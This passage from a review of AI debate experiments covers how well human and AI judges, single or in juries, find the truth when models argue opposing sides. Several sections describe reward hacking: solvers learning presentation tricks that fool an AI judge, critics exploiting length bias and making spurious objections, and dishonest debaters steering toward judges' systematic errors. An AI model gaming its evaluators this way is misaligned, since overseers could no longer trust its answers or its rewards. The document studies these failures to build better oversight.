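Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Chance could explain the gap between the final scores, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The changes of mind are stronger evidence. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who were initially wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who were initially right switched away from it. After a consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched away.

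Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, although their accuracy didn't improve, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

The people who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% accuracy, but more than half of them were still wrong. To see whether the correction carried over, the researchers also asked another group about a different statement on the same subject. That group's accuracy was 58.4%, which is too close to 50% to show much in a sample of 89 people.

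One rule probably made the false side's job harder. To stop the debaters from drifting towards agreement, the researchers required each to stay consistent with the broad truth or falsehood behind its statement. The dishonest debater therefore couldn't pick a smaller lie that is harder to catch, as a liar with a free choice would. In one debate, it had to explain American aviation policy in the 1970s as though no airline had ever flown Concorde.

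### Juries and AI judges

The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they took majority votes in groups of three people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion spread the right answer in the experiments with the Linda puzzle because anyone who had it could prove it, which people who have read the same few hundred words about nuclear fusion cannot do.

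AI judges gave much less consistent results.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little to their knowledge and could easily confuse them. To imitate people with mistaken opinions, the researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold the false general belief. Under that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

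In another test, AI judges discussed each debate in panels, with some told to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, especially when they were right. With three judges, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

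The researchers say this could challenge the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence is weak. The judges were talking among themselves, with no reward for winning, and the false instruction may have influenced the model more than the true one did. The difference between right and wrong minorities also wasn't statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed: outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. No human panel in the study showed a similar weakness, so the result is mainly a reason not to build a jury from copies of one model.

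### A critic who is allowed to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided the weak baseline by never telling an advocate to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic using the same model then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Consultancy was the same but without the critic.

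The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises correct solutions and incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything gets a low score, even if most solutions are correct. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

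Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the failed ones. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. Second, the judge had to check what the critic said. In one failed pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic. With a critic, it started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and that share fell to between 16% and 31%.

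The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. It does help explain the mixed results elsewhere, since a judge gains little from a second debater who knows no more about the subject than the judge does, or whose claims the judge accepts without checking.

Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, adding rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Like the results for double consultancy, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from an independent second opinion. But unlike debaters, who must argue to win, the critics were free to agree, and nobody in this experiment deliberately defended a false answer. The experiment therefore shows that honest disagreement can help a judge, but not how well a judge would cope with a determined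 liar. Rebuttals may matter more against such an opponent.

### Is it the truth that persuades, or the belief?

In nearly all of these experiments, the true side is also the one a knowledgeable debater would believe. An AI model arguing for the right answer may win because the evidence supports it, or because the model argues better for answers it would give anyway.

In the experiment on moral and opinion questions by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), the models' advantage when defending their own beliefs also appeared in consultancy, where a model argues without an opponent. So at least part of the advantage can't have come from an opponent exposing insincerity, the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work.

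The separate AI grader that preferred the arguments against the models' beliefs also found that these arguments cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more elaborate argument. However, the grader compared single arguments outside their debates, so it may have rewarded polish that did little to persuade the judge.

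The models didn't always use their advantage. When the researchers let them choose a side and described a judge with the opposite view, they often chose to defend the judge's view. Without a description of the judge, they rarely argued against their own view. A model that adopts the judge's view because it expects to win that way may never learn that it is more persuasive when defending its own.

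To separate the effect of arguing for the truth from the effect of arguing for what one believes, researchers need questions that have right answers but that the debaters sometimes get wrong. Kenton and colleagues used a similar setup. They let a consultant, who had no opponent, choose which answer to defend, and the judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. They also ran debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have given on its own and the other had to take the opposite side. Compared with consultancy, judges were much better at rejecting the first debater's answer when it was wrong and slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

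When the first debater was wrong, the other debater argued for the right answer only because the rules assigned it, but still helped the judge find the error. This is the best evidence in these experiments that arguing for the truth gives a debater some advantage apart from sincerity, although the judge's own knowledge may account for part of the effect.

### The questions that researchers choose

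Experimenters can count correct verdicts only on questions whose answers have already been settled in a way that others accept. Such answers tend to be demonstrable, and the true side should do best when the answer can be demonstrated.

| Kind of question | Where the answer comes from | What can expose a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (Parrish, Michael) | Readers with unlimited time | One or more quotations |
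| COVID-19 claims (Rahman) | Scientific papers | A cited finding |
| Science and technology (October 2026) | Published sources | A known event, such as Concorde's flights |
| Programming and puzzles (Elasky) | Automatic tests or a stored solution | One input or example that fails |
| Moral and opinion questions (Carro, 2025) | No agreed answer | Nothing that settles the matter |

The stories come closest to diffuse evidence. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, so their debaters often had to combine clues from different parts of the text. Questions about a character's motives may also require interpretation. But the debaters needed to show only a small part of each story, and the question writers had a particular answer in mind. A story with many faint hints for one answer and a few vivid hints for the other would be a much harder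 test.

The studies include almost no questions of judgement. In the moral debates, the researchers could measure who persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical issues, and Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, such as designing an experiment, to future work.

Diffuse evidence is easier to test than moral judgement, because a researcher can invent the facts. The researcher could use a program to generate years of monthly reports from imaginary road junctions, some safe and some dangerous, and give all the reports to the debaters. They would know which junctions were dangerous, and could vary how many reports the debaters may cite, whether the debaters may summarise them, and how much the judge knows about what was left out. Forecasting questions would be a less artificial test, since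 nobody knows the answer during the debate and events settle it later.

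## Does greater skill help truth more than falsehood?

Most experiments so far have measured the truth advantage at only one level of debating skill, so they can't test whether it grows as debaters improve. If it shrinks instead, it will be weakest when debaters are most skilled, which is when people need it most.

Greater skill could help either side of a debate. Suppose two builders disagree about why a homeowner's wall is damp, and the true cause is a cracked gutter. With practice, the builder who blames the gutter might learn to find the crack faster and film it dripping, while the builder who blames rising damp might learn which details frighten homeowners. If both improve, whether the homeowner judges more accurately depends on which builder gains more from the practice.

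### Rating debaters like chess players

Researchers often measure persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first one's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the stronger debater's chance to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Researchers run many debates and then choose the ratings that best fit the results.

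Researchers can test whether skill favors truth by giving each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing right answers and one for arguing wrong ones. If a debater is rated 50 on right answers and −50 on wrong ones, the true side has a 100-point rating advantage when the debater faces a copy of itself, and wins 64% of the time. If training then raises the ratings to 250 and 150, the debater would beat its old self in about three-quarters of debates, but the true side would still win only 64% of debates between two trained copies. If greater skill helps truth more than falsehood, the rating for right answers should rise faster than the rating for wrong ones.

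On the same numbers, if the trained debater argues for a wrong answer against the untrained one, it has 150 points to its opponent's 50 and wins 64% of the time. Kovařík and Carey expected strong debaters to win some debates from the weaker side, as strong players do in Go. They also warned that a losing debater may deliberately complicate a debate to make the result less predictable. Most of the experiments below avoid unequal skill by having a model debate a copy of itself.

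### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

The first evidence for the growth claim came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, and software checked their quotations against the text. The researchers built 20 debaters from four language models. To make some more persuasive, they had a model write several versions of each argument and a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They gave the second model neither the story nor the right answer.

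In a tournament, debaters had higher ratings when they argued for right answers than for wrong ones, and the gap was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself about different questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, even though the researchers had selected arguments only for persuasiveness.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
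|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These accuracies are for the most persuasive debaters and consultants. A true side that wins 76% of the time leads by about 200 Elo points, and one that wins 88% leads by about 350.

Consultants showed the opposite trend. As they became more persuasive, the AI judge became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the models to give helpful, honest answers, which left more room to improve at deception. If so, dishonest debaters could use the same extra skill in deception, but the effect of having an opponent outweighed it.

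The researchers also read every debate that a human judge got wrong. The most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. A more skilful honest debater could have won many of these debates.

This was not true of a logic task in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues analysed 12 debates that their strongest AI judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use this information. A better judge would probably have helped more than better debating.

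Khan and colleagues thought their result depended on the checked quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

### Is it the debaters or the judge?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for the same trend with the agent score difference, which measures how much better an advocate does with the judge when arguing for the true answer. They used 100 arithmetic word problems, one judge model and five debaters built from three AI models with and without a calculator. The difference was larger for more skilled debaters in debate, but it had no significant trend in consultancy.

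However, the difference also grew with skill when an advocate made a single argument and the judge couldn't ask questions, so the trend didn't require an opponent. The researchers suspect that consultancy did badly because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

Part of the trend in debate could also come from the measure of skill, the advocate's average score with the judge. The formula for this average can give more weight to whichever answer earns the higher score. When two copies of a model speak simultaneously, the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1, so the measures of skill and truth advantage both come from the same number. Suppose the judge's probability for the true answer is 0.7 with one model and 0.9 with another. The agent score difference is 0.85 for the first and 2.20 for the second. If nearly all the weight is on the true answer, the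 second model also looks more skilled, because log 0.9 is higher than log 0.7. With equal weights it looks less skilled, because its average score is −1.20 and the first model's is −0.78. Khan and colleagues' tournament avoids this problem, because each debater faced different opponents and argued both sides.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated judges as well as debaters. They treated a debate as a contest between the judge, who tries to find the right answer, and the debaters, who may stop the judge from finding it. They then compared the ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

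On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. The debaters' rating stayed flat as the models became more capable, so judges did about as well with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues had expected this because extra skill helps both sides. They found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, including the one Khan and colleagues used. On a fourth set, greater ability made little difference to either judges or debaters.

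The two studies disagree about whether the truth advantage grows with the debaters' skill, but neither found that it shrinks. They may disagree because they measured skill differently. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, while the other study used website votes, which a chatbot can win by being clear and pleasant without being any better at choosing evidence.

### Practising on both sides

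Unlike selecting the best of several arguments, training changes the model that writes them, and it could produce tactics that the original model would almost never have tried. An early attempt to train debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, first on transcripts of earlier debates and then by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. They adjusted the model to make the more convincing speeches more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts, partly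 because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

The training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although it never used the right answers and rewarded a convincing lie as much as a convincing truth. By the formula that links accuracy to incentives, this means the gap between the true side's chance of winning and the false side's grew by 8 points, so practice helped the true side more.

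Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who became better at persuading the judge without making it more accurate. Training also didn't improve the judge's accuracy when it read separate consultants' arguments for both answers, a setup that had closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. The consultants had trained without an opponent, so they had never had to make a case that could withstand a reply.

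### When training rewards whatever the judge accepts

In these experiments, someone else chose the answers the debaters had to defend. In real use, an AI system would propose its own answer, and its developers would want training to improve that answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether training does this on difficult competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts are the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task well.

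Researchers trained a Gemini model both to write solutions, as the solver, and to argue that those solutions were wrong, as the critic. A weaker Gemini model read the solution and the critique and gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained one solver without a critic and another that was rewarded for correct answers.

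| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge, a gain of 2 points, but the researchers consider what happened later in training more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned ways of presenting solutions that the judge rated highly whether or not the answer was right, and one of these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

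A critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. An opponent therefore seems to protect the truth only if its skill keeps up with the other debater's.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests with no limit on the length of its replies, it quickly won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. For their main results, the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless something restrains the players. A drawback of the word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

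Even with the limit, the critic sometimes relied on emphatic language or quibbled about the wording of a problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The critic also has the advantage of reading the solution before it replies, whereas the solver must write something that will survive any objection.

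Debates can therefore reward true answers even when the verdicts are unreliable, so the incentive claim can hold where the win-rate claim fails badly. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent research by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. These results are compatible. If the judge ends up accepting only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, it wrongly rejects 90% of correct solutions, but the solver is still five times as likely to win with a correct solution as with an incorrect one.

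### Knowing the answer and getting it across

The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early in training. To find out whether the critic lacked knowledge, Kenton and colleagues trained it separately in two ways, this time using the correct answers. In one version it had to classify solutions as right or wrong, and in the other it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict by supporting right solutions and attacking wrong ones.

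The critic learned to recognise right and wrong solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked. Either way, better recognition would not have helped much, because the critic could already recognise more than it could convince the judge of. Answers in mathematics are unusually easy to demonstrate, so the problem could well be worse in other subjects.

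Another result points to a possible advantage for falsehood. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems. Solvers that learned from the judge's verdicts had less trouble earning rewards on new problems, although their accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mathematical skill may apply to only some problems, while a weakness in the judge may be the same in all of them. A debater who finds such a weakness can reuse it, but an honest debater has to find a new argument each time.

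More debate can partly make up for a poor judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, a solver without a critic very quickly began exploiting it. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With both, accuracy was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critic but no replies. The replies contained a lot of bluster, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them.

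### Mistakes that a skilled debater can look for

Some of a judge's errors are random. A tired judge may misread a sentence today and understand it tomorrow, so asking twice helps. Systematic errors are the same every time, so a debater can learn them. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They think it is crucial how well the judge does on the worst claim a debater can steer towards, not just on average.

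In the five-stone game, a single mistake by the judge was enough to let a false answer win. Skill increases this risk, because a debater who knows the judge's weaknesses and can steer the debate towards more sub-claims is more likely to reach one the judge gets wrong.

Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries, because a liar then has to find a sub-claim that most jurors get wrong. The table gives the liar's chance of finding one if each juror is wrong about 5% of sub-claims and the majority decides.

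| Sub-claims the liar can steer towards | One judge | Three jurors with unrelated errors | Three jurors with the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 52% | 99% |

Seven jurors with unrelated errors would reduce the 52% to about 2%. But if the jurors all make the same errors, adding more doesn't help. Copies of one AI model are likely to share many errors, and different models that learned from similar text may too. People also share some biases, so a human jury's errors aren't automatically unrelated either.

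In the October 2026 jury experiments, which tested part of this proposal, larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. But the debaters defended fixed statements and weren't trained against the jurors, so they couldn't search for weaknesses the jurors shared. A proper test would train debaters against one jury and then check whether their tactics also worked on different jurors.

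### How far do the trends extend?

A trend among today's models may not continue. Engels and colleagues tested a theory of how performance at a task depends on general ability. In this theory, extra ability doesn't help below some level because the model can't do the task at all. Above that level, performance improves with ability until the model does the task about as well as anyone can, then levels off. They found this pattern when AI models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. If the truth advantage follows a similar curve, experiments on models in the rising part can't show where it will level off or whether it will later fall.

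They also estimated how well debate would work if a trusted model checked a stronger one, which then checked a still stronger one, and so on. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the chance that every check would succeed was 51.7%, even with the best number of steps. In the three other oversight games they studied, it was below 14%. Even debate's 51.7% is far too low to rely on for anything dangerous, and it falls further when the systems being checked are stronger.

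These forecasts depend on the judge's ability as well as the debaters'. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics without debate, using a fixed AI judge's approval as the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge, but the judges accepted many more wrong answers.

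| Judge (size in parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 27% | 89% |

The table covers the smaller of his two solvers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally held up better, but size alone was a poor guide, since the three largest judges had very different results. Judges' accuracy before training also greatly overstated their accuracy afterward. The best judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and nearly half later, including fluent solutions in which only the final addition was wrong. An experiment that measures the truth advantage with untrained debaters may overstate it for the same reason.

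Wang's study was too small to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of the gap between judge and solver. The distinction matters for forecasts because bringing judges up to a fixed standard could keep debate working if only their own ability matters, but they would have to keep improving as fast as the debaters if the gap does.

All of these trends also come from models that may be poor liars because their developers trained them to be mostly honest. Kenton and colleagues tried to correct for this in August 2026 by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, apparently because solving the problems was an easier way to win than lying about them. This result is encouraging, but they call the test relatively mild and leave the harder case, a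 model that has already learned to deceive, for future work.
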